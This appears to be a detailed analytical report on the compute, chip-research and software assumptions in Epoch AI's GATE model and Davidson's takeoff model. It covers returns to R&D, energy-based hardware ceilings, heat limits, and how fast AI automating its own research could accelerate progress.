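The first row reproduces Davidson's figure. The lower rows show that his 5.2 depends on setting $\lambda$ to 1. GPU progress after 2006 was less than half as fast as earlier progress, and with a low $\lambda$, slower spending growth can explain little of the slowdown. Rising difficulty has to explain the rest, so the estimated returns are lower. This calculation is rough, and it compares GPUs after 2006 with other kinds of chips before then. But the three rows give similar predictions if research budgets stay flat, and predictions that differ by a factor of several hundred if spending surges, even though all three fit the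 same history.

The Stockfish estimate is weak evidence for which row is right. Its input is computer tests, not engineers, although Epoch AI describes the 0.4 in *GATE* as an estimate for human labor. Erdil and colleagues warn that Stockfish's developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make tests look more productive than they are, and they found no way to correct for this. Epoch AI says it anchors only "weakly" to the figure, which it chose because no other field had data nearly as good.

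There is also some doubt about which increases in research input the exponent should discount. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* points out that the Full Takeoff Model calls its exponent a "parallelization penalty", which refers to people working at the same time, but applies it to every increase in research input. If AI wrote all the code for an unchanged number of researchers, each team would get more done without additional teams duplicating its work. A $\lambda$ estimated from a period when research grew by adding people may therefore be too low if AI instead speeds up existing researchers.

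### From labor to money in GATE

*GATE* gets its default $\lambda$ of 0.14 by rounding the Stockfish figure to 0.4 and multiplying it by 0.35, the elasticity of research labor with respect to research budgets. If budgets rise by 1%, research labor rises by 0.35%. The rest of the money goes to higher pay for the same people, or to hiring people who add less. Ten times the money therefore buys only 2.2 times the labor.

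The paper gives no source for the 0.35. It calculates its range for $\lambda$ by varying both numbers together, from 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to 1 × 1 = 1.

The long-run return to money in *GATE* is about 1.8 because Epoch AI set $\phi$ as if Davidson's 5.2 were the return to labor. But Davidson measured his inputs in dollars. If higher pay used up part of the budget between 2006 and 2022, the 5.2 already reflects that loss, and *GATE* counts it twice.

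The paper's derivation is faulty, but its result fits the data better than the value implied by Epoch AI's documentation. For a $\lambda$ of 0.14, the table above gives a $\phi$ of about 0.08, almost exactly the paper's 0.0769. The documentation implies a $\phi$ of 0.027, and with that value the same calculation predicts that GPUs should have improved by about 49% a year between 2006 and 2022. They improved by 28% a year. If $\lambda$ is 0.14, the long-run returns of 1.8 implied by the paper's $\phi$ are therefore more plausible than the 5.2 implied by the documentation's.

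An elasticity as low as 0.35 makes sense in the short run, because experienced chip designers are scarce and companies bid against each other for them. Over decades, higher pay draws more students into the field. Bloom and colleagues' count of researchers grew by 6.7% a year over four decades and Davidson's measure of cumulative spending by 7.9%, which suggests that labor nearly kept pace with spending. However, a count based on average wages can't show whether the additional researchers were as good as the earlier ones. The elasticity should also rise as AI takes over research work, since companies can buy more computing power without outbidding each other for engineers.

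| Elasticity | $\lambda$ for money | Returns with $\phi$ = 0.0769 | Growth rate with ten times the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 1.26 times as high |
| 0.35 (default) | 0.14 | 1.8 | 1.38 times as high |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 1.58 times as high |
| 1 | 0.40 | 5.2 | 2.51 times as high |

In the hand calculations above, a decade of tenfold spending produces a 28-fold gain. An elasticity of 1 would raise this to 255-fold, a difference of about one order of magnitude of effective compute, or roughly a year of progress at the pace of recent trends. An elasticity of 0.25 would change the gain little. A wrong guess about the elasticity could therefore underestimate chip progress by much more than it could overestimate it.

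### How much the world spends on chip research

Epoch AI extrapolated its estimate of \$100 billion a year in research spending from Intel, which spent \$17.5 billion in 2022, the most of the five companies that the paper lists. Epoch AI assumed that research budgets follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest company spends half as much as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. For 100 companies, this gives a total of about \$90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up.

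The assumed number of companies has little effect on the total because the smallest ones spend so little. The total would be \$79 billion with 50 companies and \$103 billion with 200. The assumed distribution also fits the listed companies fairly well. It predicts \$40 billion for the top five, while Intel, TSMC, Nvidia, AMD and ASML together spent about \$37 billion. However, the list leaves out Samsung, Qualcomm and Broadcom, so the true top five spent more than that. Davidson estimates from an industry count that semiconductor research spending was \$70–80 billion a year at the start of the 2020s. If that grew by 5% to 9% a year, it would reach \$80–105 billion by 2025, which supports Epoch AI's number.

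More recent company accounts show a flaw in the method: scaling up from the largest spender can produce a falling estimate when combined spending is rising. Intel's research spending slipped to about \$16.5 billion in 2024, so the same procedure would now give a lower total of \$86 billion. But Nvidia's spending rose to about \$12.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, from \$5.3 billion three years earlier, and AMD's rose from \$5 billion to about \$6.5 billion. Together, the three companies spent nearly 30% more than before.

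Which research spending to count is a bigger uncertainty. Davidson guesses that spending on research aimed specifically at AI chips was a few billion dollars a year, and he puts spending on all computing and electronics research at around \$400 billion. He thinks the narrow category matters more over a few years, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and the broad one matters more over longer periods, when progress may need new kinds of computers. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 100, as much as the whole range that *GATE* allows.

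### How fast chips are improving now

*GATE*'s starting rate of 27.5% a year agrees with the 28% in Davidson's GPU data. The newest measurements give faster rates. Epoch AI's 2026 figure for spending on AI chips implies a rate of 40% a year since 2023, and the comparison of Nvidia's chips since 2016 gives a similar rate. Using Davidson's method, dividing 40% by 5.4% would give returns of 7.4, above the top of his range.

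Part of the difference comes from which chips each dataset includes. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* uses 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, most of them not common in machine learning, and a separate set of 47 chips used in notable machine learning experiments. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) includes only GPUs used to train large AI models or designed for machine learning.

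The estimates also depend on number format. Our World in Data counts 32-bit operations, but AI developers mostly train with shorter numbers, which chips process faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs? (2026)* lists 16-bit units and Tensor Cores, circuits for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, among Nvidia's additions, and describes such specialization as a way to keep improving performance "at least temporarily". The gap between 28% and 40% a year adds up to a factor of three over nine years. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so one or two halvings could account for most of that gap. Only three halvings separate 32 bits from 4, so a forecaster who extends the 40% trend for decades may be extending a gain that will run out.

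Other published trends measure something different. R&D World reports that the 16-bit performance of machine learning hardware doubles every 1.9 years, or 36% a year, but this is speed per chip, and chips have become more expensive. Even speed per dollar is based on a chip's theoretical maximum speed. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that such figures increasingly misrepresent real performance as chip designs diverge. Speed per dollar also understates engineering progress when demand pushes up chip prices.

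Davidson's model predicted that cumulative research spending, and with it price-performance, would grow more slowly in the 2020s than before, until the world recognized AI's importance. For AI chips, the opposite seems to have happened. Davidson had noted that a narrower measure of research, limited to AI chips, might have predicted an acceleration.

Nvidia's research budget grew by about 30% a year over the three years to January 2025, which suggests that he was right about the narrower measure. If that budget is the relevant input, a 40% improvement implies returns of only about 1.3, compared with 7.4 if the input is the whole industry's spending. With returns of 1.3, chips have improved quickly because research budgets grew rapidly, and progress would slow soon after budgets levelled off. With returns of 7.4, ordinary budget growth would be enough to sustain the same rate of progress.

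## Engineering estimates of the hardware ceiling

Chips can't keep improving at 40% a year forever, because every calculation uses energy. The hardware ceiling in *GATE*, $10^{23}$ FLOP per year per dollar, is based on an estimate of the least energy a chip could use per calculation. Epoch AI converts that energy into a dollar cost using a procedure it credits to Davidson's 2023 report.

### The least energy per operation

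*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum number of FLOP a chip could perform per joule. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) is the technology used in practically all of today's processors. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules of heat at room temperature. Real chips need more energy than this because they have to store bits reliably and move them around.

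Ho and colleagues considered five uses of energy: switching transistors, charging the wires between them, brief short circuits during switching, leakage from idle transistors, and storing information. They kept the first two. They calculate that short circuits change the result by a factor of 1.5 at most, and that storage uses very little. Industry forecasts from the early 2000s expected leakage to become the largest cost, but a new transistor design, the FinFET, reduced it by orders of magnitude. The energy per operation is then

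$$E = Q_S N + C_L L N V^2$$

where the left term is for transistors and the right term is for wires.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch, $Q_S$ | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ joules | Earlier estimates; the low end is about ten times Landauer's floor |
| Transistors switched per operation, $N$, with one wire each | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 10% switch at once; the high end allows for control circuits |
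| Wire capacitance, $C_L$ | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ to $2 \times 10^{-10}$ farads per meter | The high end is today's value, which has barely changed since 2007 |
| Average wire length, $L$ | 12.5 to 190 nanometers | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Supply voltage, $V$ | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges and got a central estimate of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. This gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the limit is between $10^{15}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{16}$.

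$N$ is the least certain input. It multiplies both terms and accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, so the estimate depends more on the minimum circuitry a useful chip needs than on fundamental physics. Ho and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

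The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. At 16 bits the limit is therefore 16 times lower, about $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves $1.4 \times 10^{12}$, so the central estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. In a summary on Epoch AI's website, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times. In the 15 years before the paper, the energy efficiency of GPUs doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take 21 years, until the mid-2040s.

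### From joules to dollars

Epoch AI assumes that electricity will eventually cost \$0.01 per kilowatt-hour, compared with about \$0.10 today. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so a dollar would buy $3.6 \times 10^8$ joules at that price. At $5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per joule, this is enough for $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds down to $10^{24}$. Spreading this over a ten-year chip life gives the ceiling of $10^{23}$ FLOP per year per dollar.

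The ceiling is five orders of magnitude above *GATE*'s starting value. The table breaks this gap down by source, comparing the ceiling with an H100 that costs \$40,000, the price used for the starting value, and runs for ten years.

| Source of the headroom | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| More computation per joule | 2.3 |
| Electricity at \$0.01 instead of \$0.10 per kilowatt-hour | 1.0 |
| Chips that cost nothing, so that buyers pay only for electricity | 0.8 |
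| 4-bit operations at the ceiling, 16-bit operations at the start | 1.2 |
| Rounding | −0.3 |
| Total | 5.0 |

Less than half of the headroom comes from better energy efficiency. The 1.2 orders of magnitude from precision arise because *GATE*'s starting value is in 16-bit operations on the H100, while its ceiling is in 4-bit operations. The appendix gives the 16-bit limit, about $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per joule, but then uses the 4-bit one. With 16-bit operations throughout, the ceiling is about $10^{22}$ and the headroom is about four orders of magnitude.

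This correction barely affects the next decade. In the hand calculations with constant underlying growth, it lowers the ten-year gain in chip efficiency from 11.5 times to 10.8 times, but the 30-year gain from about 360 times to 230 times.

Some of the 1.2 orders of magnitude could be a real gain if developers switch to shorter numbers. Ho and colleagues note that neural networks can train with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. But halving the bits per number only about doubles the speed of existing chips, so going from 16 bits to 4 would gain about 0.6 orders of magnitude. Training would get the full benefit only if a 4-bit operation contributed as much as a 16-bit one.

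### Cheap electricity and almost free chips

Epoch AI gives no argument for a tenfold fall in electricity prices. If the price stays at \$0.10, the 16-bit ceiling is about $10^{21}$, the bottom of *GATE*'s range. Ho and colleagues point out that energy has become cheaper far more slowly than computing hardware. A commenter on the essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* argues that solar panels already convert a large share of sunlight, so cheaper solar power has to come from lower production and maintenance costs.

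The ten-year chip life also conflicts with the rest of the model. *GATE* depreciates chips by 30% a year, which implies an average life of 3.3 years. Ho and colleagues assume about five years. A shorter life raises the ceiling because Epoch AI divides a fixed amount of computation per dollar by the chip's life in years. Using *GATE*'s depreciation rate would triple the ceiling.

A more serious problem is that the calculation leaves out the price of the chip. A chip that draws 700 watts, as the H100 does, would use about \$610 of electricity in ten years at \$0.01 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity would dominate the cost only if a chip 207 times as fast as the H100 sold for much less than \$610. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 sold for \$30,000 in August 2023. If the new chip sold for \$610, buyers would spend half their money on chips and get half the computation that the ceiling implies.

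Some of the gap between \$30,000 and \$610 is profit. Ho and colleagues say that electricity costs are becoming comparable to manufacturing costs before markups, and estimate that an H100 uses about \$3,000 of electricity over its five-year life. Competition could therefore cut much of the price, but reaching \$610 would still require manufacturing to become several times cheaper while chips became 200 times faster.

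Those two goals conflict. Lowering the voltage saves energy but slows a chip down, so the same work takes more chips. Another comment in the same discussion says buyers can get better energy efficiency by spending more on hardware that runs at lower clock speeds. Chips at the energy limit might be too slow to be the cheapest way to compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that maximizing FLOP per joule and joules per dollar separately may not give the true maximum, and that other bottlenecks could come first. This is one reason it gives a wide range for the ceiling.

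Transistor size is one such bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* concludes that miniaturization will likely stop by the time key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometers. The shortest wires in the energy model correspond to transistor gates of 0.5 nanometers, slightly beyond that point. The industry's much less optimistic 2022 roadmap projects that by 2037 transistor spacing will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers, voltage will fall only to 0.6 volts, and wire capacitance will not improve. With these values and the middle of the range for $N$, the energy for wires alone would limit chips to about 11 times the H100's efficiency. The roadmap is a forecast, not a physical limit, but a 207-fold gain would require progress well beyond it.

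### Memory and data movement

Ho and colleagues count mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. This is reasonable for an upper bound, but real chips also have to fetch numbers from memory. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation on a modern chip takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is $10^{-15}$ joules), while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. The H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation in total, so arithmetic may account for only about a fifth of the total.

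If only arithmetic became more efficient, memory access would use most of a chip's energy. At the 16-bit limit, an operation would take 3.4 femtojoules, and reading one bit from today's memory would take as much energy as about 1,450 operations. Chips could then approach the limit only if memory improved by a similar factor or if programs reused each number thousands of times.

The starting value in *GATE* uses the H100's peak speed, which the chip reaches only when memory supplies data fast enough. Designers can reduce this problem by getting more computation from each piece of data. According to *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, FuriosaAI's RNGD accelerator does this by replacing ordinary matrix multiplication with a more general operation. This complicates any fixed ceiling on FLOP per dollar, because the amount of useful work in a FLOP can change with the design.

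### The cap from waste heat

*GATE* uses the same energy estimate to cap the world's computation, because nearly all the energy a chip uses becomes heat. Epoch AI assumes that computers can release at most 1% of the heat that Earth radiates, or $5 \times 10^{22}$ joules a year, about 100 times the world's current energy use. At $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per joule, this heat limit allows $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP a year.

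The low end of the range, $8.6 \times 10^{34}$, combines today's world energy use with a chip efficiency two standard deviations below the central estimate. The high end, $5 \times 10^{41}$, assumes that computers release as much heat as the whole planet does now and that chip efficiency is two standard deviations above the central estimate.

The heat cap takes effect gradually. When the stock of chips reaches a tenth of the cap, 9% of the computation is unusable, and when the stock equals the cap, half is. The heat cap has almost no effect until the world has an enormous number of chips, whereas a low hardware ceiling makes every training run more expensive.

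*GATE* starts with $10^{28}$ FLOP a year of compute for running AI. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If the world's total compute grew that fast, which is optimistic, it would reach the low cap after 12 years, the default after 17 and the high one after 23.

Money would run out long before then. In 17 years, chips in the hand calculations become only about 50 times as efficient, so buying enough of them to reach the default cap would cost nearly 40,000 years of today's world output. Even with chips at the hardware ceiling, it would cost 18 years of output. The cap can therefore matter only after AI has made the economy many times larger, probably after full automation. With *GATE*'s default settings, full automation takes a training run of $10^{34}$ effective FLOP, which is 1/20,000 of the cap even if algorithms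 never improve.

The cap also assumes that chips have already reached the energy limit. H100s would produce the same heat while performing only $7 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP a year, so a more realistic cap would start about 2,800 times lower and rise as chips improved.

Solar panels add less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels because they mostly capture sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold. If AI used 10% to 30% of that energy, the share Forethought suggests for electricity, it would have roughly three to nine times the energy that Epoch AI allows. Solar panels in space could raise energy capture by another factor of a billion, and computers in space wouldn't heat Earth at all.

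Chip manufacturing is a nearer limit. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that factories are unlikely to provide more than $10^{36}$ FLOP in total by 2034 because of shortages of skilled workers. That is 1/200 of the compute possible in a single year at the default heat cap, but 100 times the compute of *GATE*'s final training run.

### Beyond CMOS

The energy estimate covers only digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and lose nearly all their switching energy as heat. It leaves out analog chips, optical connections, computing inside memory, and carbon nanotube wires. If one of these technologies succeeded, the estimated ceiling could be too low.

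Forethought estimated in 2025 that chips' energy efficiency could improve by about two more orders of magnitude within CMOS, and by about six if chips approached Landauer's limit. The CMOS figure comes from Epoch AI's work, so it doesn't independently confirm that work. The larger figure assumes about 10 bit erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives a limit of $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per joule. Forethought compares this with about $10^{13}$ for chips in 2025, without naming a chip or a precision.

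If that $10^{13}$ refers to 8-bit operations, it is consistent with Ho and colleagues' model. Their limit at 8 bits would be about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$, or 120 times higher, compared with 207 times for the H100. The 2.7-year doubling time similarly implies roughly 100-fold headroom in 2026. Neither calculation replaces a measurement of the newest accelerators, whose 4-bit and 8-bit ratings would need careful conversion.

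The estimate of six orders of magnitude of headroom is optimistic even for a new technology. Ho and colleagues think storing bits reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, which would reduce the headroom to roughly five orders of magnitude. Forethought's calculation also leaves out the energy used by wires. Forethought describes its estimate as a rough research note and says progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits.

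Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only when a computer erases information. Reversible chips would recover most of the energy stored in their transistors instead of losing it as heat. Ho and colleagues say this would require substantial redesign and is very hard to do in digital CMOS, so they leave it out.

The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* is skeptical of most of the alternatives. It rates optical computing as the most promising because one beam of light can carry many signals at once, so parts that cost ten times as much might carry 100 times the information. The author expects quantum computers to offer small speedups on a few problems, rejects superconducting chips because they need extreme cold and larger components, and thinks reversible computing makes most sense in space, where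 energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove. These are one writer's judgments and are not based on a cost model.

A breakthrough would also be hard to represent in *GATE*. At the same electricity price and chip life as before, Forethought's figure for Landauer's limit implies about $10^{27}$ FLOP per year per dollar, which is 100 times the highest ceiling in the range. The ceiling is fixed for the whole simulation, so a user who expects a new kind of chip in 2045 can only raise it from the start. Doing so makes ordinary chips improve slightly faster in 2026.

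## Why software assumptions usually move the date more

Chip research has historically had higher returns than software research. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has brought about 5.2 doublings of chip efficiency, while Epoch AI uses returns of about 1.25 for software. Progress therefore slows much faster in software than in chips. In *GATE*, if spending stays the same, a tenfold improvement lowers the growth rate by 16% for chips and 52% for algorithms. Based on returns alone, chips should affect the automation date more.

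Little evidence supports the software estimate. Epoch AI found returns of 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, and median returns above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logic puzzles. Each of the last four estimates uses a single average growth rate and a count of people who published in the field, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1.

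GATE applies the same discount for money to both technologies, so long-run returns per dollar are 0.44 for software and 1.8 for chips. The discount makes more sense for software, because its undiscounted return of 1.25 comes largely from counts of researchers. With or without the discount, returns to chip research are about four times as high as returns to software research.

### Ten years of software progress

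Software assumptions usually move the date more because software starts out improving faster than chips. Studies cited in *GATE* found that the compute needed to train a neural network to a given accuracy has halved every 9 to 16 months. Epoch AI sets the initial growth rate at 70% a year for software, or one halving a year, and 27.5% for chips.

Software has the same kind of ceiling term as chips, so the same formula applies. The table shows the ten-year gain in software efficiency at the lowest, default and highest ceilings in GATE's range. The last column shows how much moving the hardware ceiling across its own range matters under similar spending.

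| Software research spending | Ceiling 50 | Ceiling $10^4$ | Ceiling $10^8$ | Lowest to highest, in orders of magnitude | Same for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to hold underlying growth at 70% | 26× | 135× | 338× | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Ten times the starting level (\$50 billion) | 18× | 42× | 58× | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Constant (\$5 billion) | 13× | 24× | 31× | 0.37 | 0.09 |

In the top row, the software ceiling matters ten times as much as the hardware ceiling. A ceiling's effect grows roughly with the square of the progress already made, and software progresses about two and a half times faster than hardware. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, a spread of 1.1 orders of magnitude moves the automation date by about 13 months. If it grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the same spread moves the date by almost three years.

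But the top row requires an impossible budget. With GATE's exponents and default ceiling, software research spending would have to grow about 74,000-fold in ten years to offset the rising difficulty. It would reach \$370 trillion a year, more than three times today's world output. Chip research, also with its default ceiling, needs only a 3.8-fold increase to keep its underlying growth steady. The 2.1 orders of magnitude that software supplied in the ten-year climb to full automation described above therefore come from an assumption that is impossible under GATE's own parameters.

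The top row becomes affordable if a dollar of software research has returns of 1.25 instead of 0.44, because spending would then have to rise about 50-fold, to \$250 billion a year. Returns could be that high if companies could buy AI researchers as easily as computing power, without bidding up salaries.

With constant budgets, software efficiency rises 24-fold in ten years and 80-fold in twenty, compared with 9.5-fold and 47-fold for chips. Chips improve faster than software after about eight years, but their total gain doesn't catch up until about year 32, when both are nearly 190 times as efficient as at the start.

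### What else favors software

Better algorithms also take effect sooner than better chip designs, which take effect only as new chips replace old ones. If software efficiency doubled overnight, the world's effective compute would double the same day. If chip efficiency doubled instead, the stock of compute would be only 55% larger after a year than it would otherwise have been, and 80% larger after two. These figures assume that spending on chips grows by 23% a year and that old chips wear out at GATE's rate of 30% a year. GATE's extra costs for rapid expansion and the time needed to bring a new design into production would slow the hardware gain further.

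Increasing software research tenfold is also cheaper, costing \$45 billion a year in GATE compared with \$900 billion for chip research.

GATE's starting growth rates for software and hardware may both be too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists newer estimates of algorithmic progress, which are threefold a year for pretraining, the main phase of training, and 3.5-fold or tenfold a year for all improvements together. GATE's starting rate for algorithmic progress, 70%, is about twofold a year. Chips have improved by about 40% a year lately.

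The table compares the two technologies after ten years, with constant research budgets and default ceilings except where noted.

| Change in assumption | Software, in orders of magnitude | Hardware, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from the bottom to the top of its range | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Difficulty exponent from the top to the bottom of its range | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Starting growth from GATE's default to a recent estimate (3.5-fold a year for software, 40% for chips) | 0.44 | 0.34 |
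| Ten times the research budget | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| An extra \$95 billion of research a year | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Software moves effective compute more than chips do in every row except the one for a tenfold budget increase. That increase helps chips slightly more because the difficulty of improving them rises more slowly. The same number of extra dollars adds four times as much when spent on software, but this depends on GATE's small starting software budget of \$5 billion. If that budget were \$25 billion, the top of GATE's range, an extra \$95 billion for software would add only 0.16 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

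The ranges influence these results too. GATE's software ceilings cover more than six orders of magnitude, while its hardware ceilings cover four. Nobody has a theory of the limits of algorithms comparable to the energy estimate behind the hardware ceiling. Epoch AI calls its value for the software ceiling "highly speculative" and offers three rough arguments for it:

- A calculation of the smallest network that could classify the images in ImageNet, a standard test set, suggests that a leading image classifier could have used about ten orders of magnitude less compute.
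- A person's brain performs roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP in 30 years of life, which is 12 orders of magnitude below Davidson's training requirement.
- Algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks another four are more likely than not.

The default follows the most cautious of the three. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. It starts from an estimate that training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning. The rest comes from better data and learning algorithms, and Forethought says this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

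### When AI does the research

So far, money has been the only input to research. The comparison changes if AI does the work, because better software then means more researchers. Epoch AI shows this with a simple case. If AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to software efficiency, $S$. The law of motion without a ceiling becomes

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} \propto S^{\lambda - \phi}$$

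As software improves, growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\phi$, which means that returns are above 1, and slows down if returns are below 1. With a $\lambda$ of 0.4, a tenfold improvement in software slows further progress by 17% if returns are 0.83, as for Stockfish. It speeds progress up by 20% if returns are 1.25 and by 74% if they are 2.5, the value Kokotajlo prefers. After four orders of magnitude of software improvement, progress runs at about half its original speed with returns of 0.83, twice with 1.25 and nine times with 2.5.

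Software returns are low enough that their plausible values lie on both sides of 1, which makes software assumptions more influential in such a model. Davidson's estimates for chips, 4.3 to 7.1, are all far above 1. This probably helps explain why software returns rank fourth in Davidson's list of what matters for takeoff speed, while hardware returns rank eighth or lower.

GATE mostly lacks this mechanism, because its research input is money. Potlogea and Ho say that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew at absurd rates, for example more than 1,000% a year. Even without a ceiling, GATE's default exponents imply that a hundredfold improvement in the first year would take about 250 million times the starting research budget, or more than 11,000 years of today's world output. The same optimistic software assumptions therefore produce much less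 acceleration in GATE than in the Full Takeoff Model.

Chip research can also be part of the feedback loop. Suppose AI does all the research on both chips and software, and the world spends a fixed amount on chips each year. Once new chips have replaced old ones, research effort is proportional to hardware efficiency times software efficiency. Growth then speeds up if the returns to hardware and software research add up to more than 1. The software return estimated from Stockfish is only 0.83, but adding 1.3 for chips, the low estimate based on Nvidia's research budget, gives 2.1. Epoch AI also argues more generally that growth from software and hardware together needs much weaker conditions than growth from software alone. The calculation ignores the machines and factories that chip research needs, so it shows whether growth would eventually accelerate, but not how soon.

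### Models that treat chips differently

Other recent models differ from GATE and the Full Takeoff Model in whether chips respond to research at all.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, takes compute growth as an outside input and does not model the automation of chip research. It estimates the compute needed to fully automate coding from a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, rather than from a comparison with the brain. In most of its simulations, most progress comes from software.

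Compute still changes the date. With one set of median parameters, the new model predicts that AI will match a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than its predecessor did. The forecasters attribute about one year of the delay to slower projected growth in compute and research staff, and another year to including the computing power that experiments need. The rest comes from smaller speedups from AI before coding is fully automated (two years) and revised estimates of other parameters (one year). Assuming faster chip progress would shorten the delay somewhat, but the model can't be used to estimate how much research money that progress would require.

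Chip research matters more after coding is automated. In 38% of the simulations, improvements in AI's research judgment alone are enough to make each doubling of research speed faster than the last. In the others, the project needs more compute or further automation of coding to keep accelerating. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, puts the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with 43% in the model. One of his main reasons is that the model leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He thinks these have longer lead times than software, but that a year could be enough for them to matter.

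The same forecasters report that the Full Takeoff Model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for recent data. They say its median was 2040 when Davidson created it. They also say compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, but they don't separate the two effects. They put GATE's date at 2034 with its median parameters.

Forethought's analysis starts after AI has fully automated AI research, so it doesn't forecast the date of automation. It holds compute fixed and estimates how far software alone could go. Its median assumptions are an initial eightfold speedup and returns of 1.2, with returns falling steadily to zero at the software ceiling. Returns drop below 1 after one-sixth of the distance to the ceiling, which is 1 to 2.7 orders of magnitude. Progress then slows, but from a very high speed. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that more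 than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Better chips would add to this progress, so holding compute fixed makes the estimate cautious.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models progress in several sectors as depending on research. Advances in one sector help the others, and higher output funds more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that would become infinite in finite time. The other sectors speed up the process even though people still do nearly all the work there. The result supports giving software assumptions the most weight, but it also suggests that a model that holds chips fixed leaves out a real source of acceleration.

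Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion with a model that has no chip research. Their calibrated version holds compute fixed because, they argue, feedback through the wider economy is slower than feedback through algorithms. They measure AI capabilities with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents launched, though they think this figure is rising.

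Their model gives a condition for acceleration, not a date. An extended version lets output fund more compute, which it assumes accumulates in proportion to output. If AI also made chips cheaper, the same output would buy more compute, so this version probably understates the effect of growth on AI.

### Do experiments need more chips?

All these results depend on whether software research can speed up without more computing power. Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, so they may need more chips to test more ideas.

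Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1, more labor always helps, with diminishing returns. Below 1, a fixed amount of compute eventually limits progress, however much labor is available. The table shows the effect of 900 times as much research labor, the increase Forethought assumes when AI replaces every researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. In these calculations, compute stays fixed, and labor and compute start out equally important. The last column applies a spending exponent of 0.4 to the increase in research effort.

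| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort | Limit with unlimited labor | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240× | None | 9× |
| 1 | 30× | None | 3.9× |
| 0.8 | 8× | 16× | 2.3× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 1.3× |

Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1 and calls this an important assumption. Its median eightfold speedup is about twice the value in the table for that elasticity, partly because Forethought also uses surveys and other evidence. The exponent of 0.4 may be too low for AI that thinks faster, since faster thinking doesn't duplicate work the way adding researchers does. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* emphasizes the opposite risk, because additional AI researchers help only if research can be divided into different useful tasks done at the same time.

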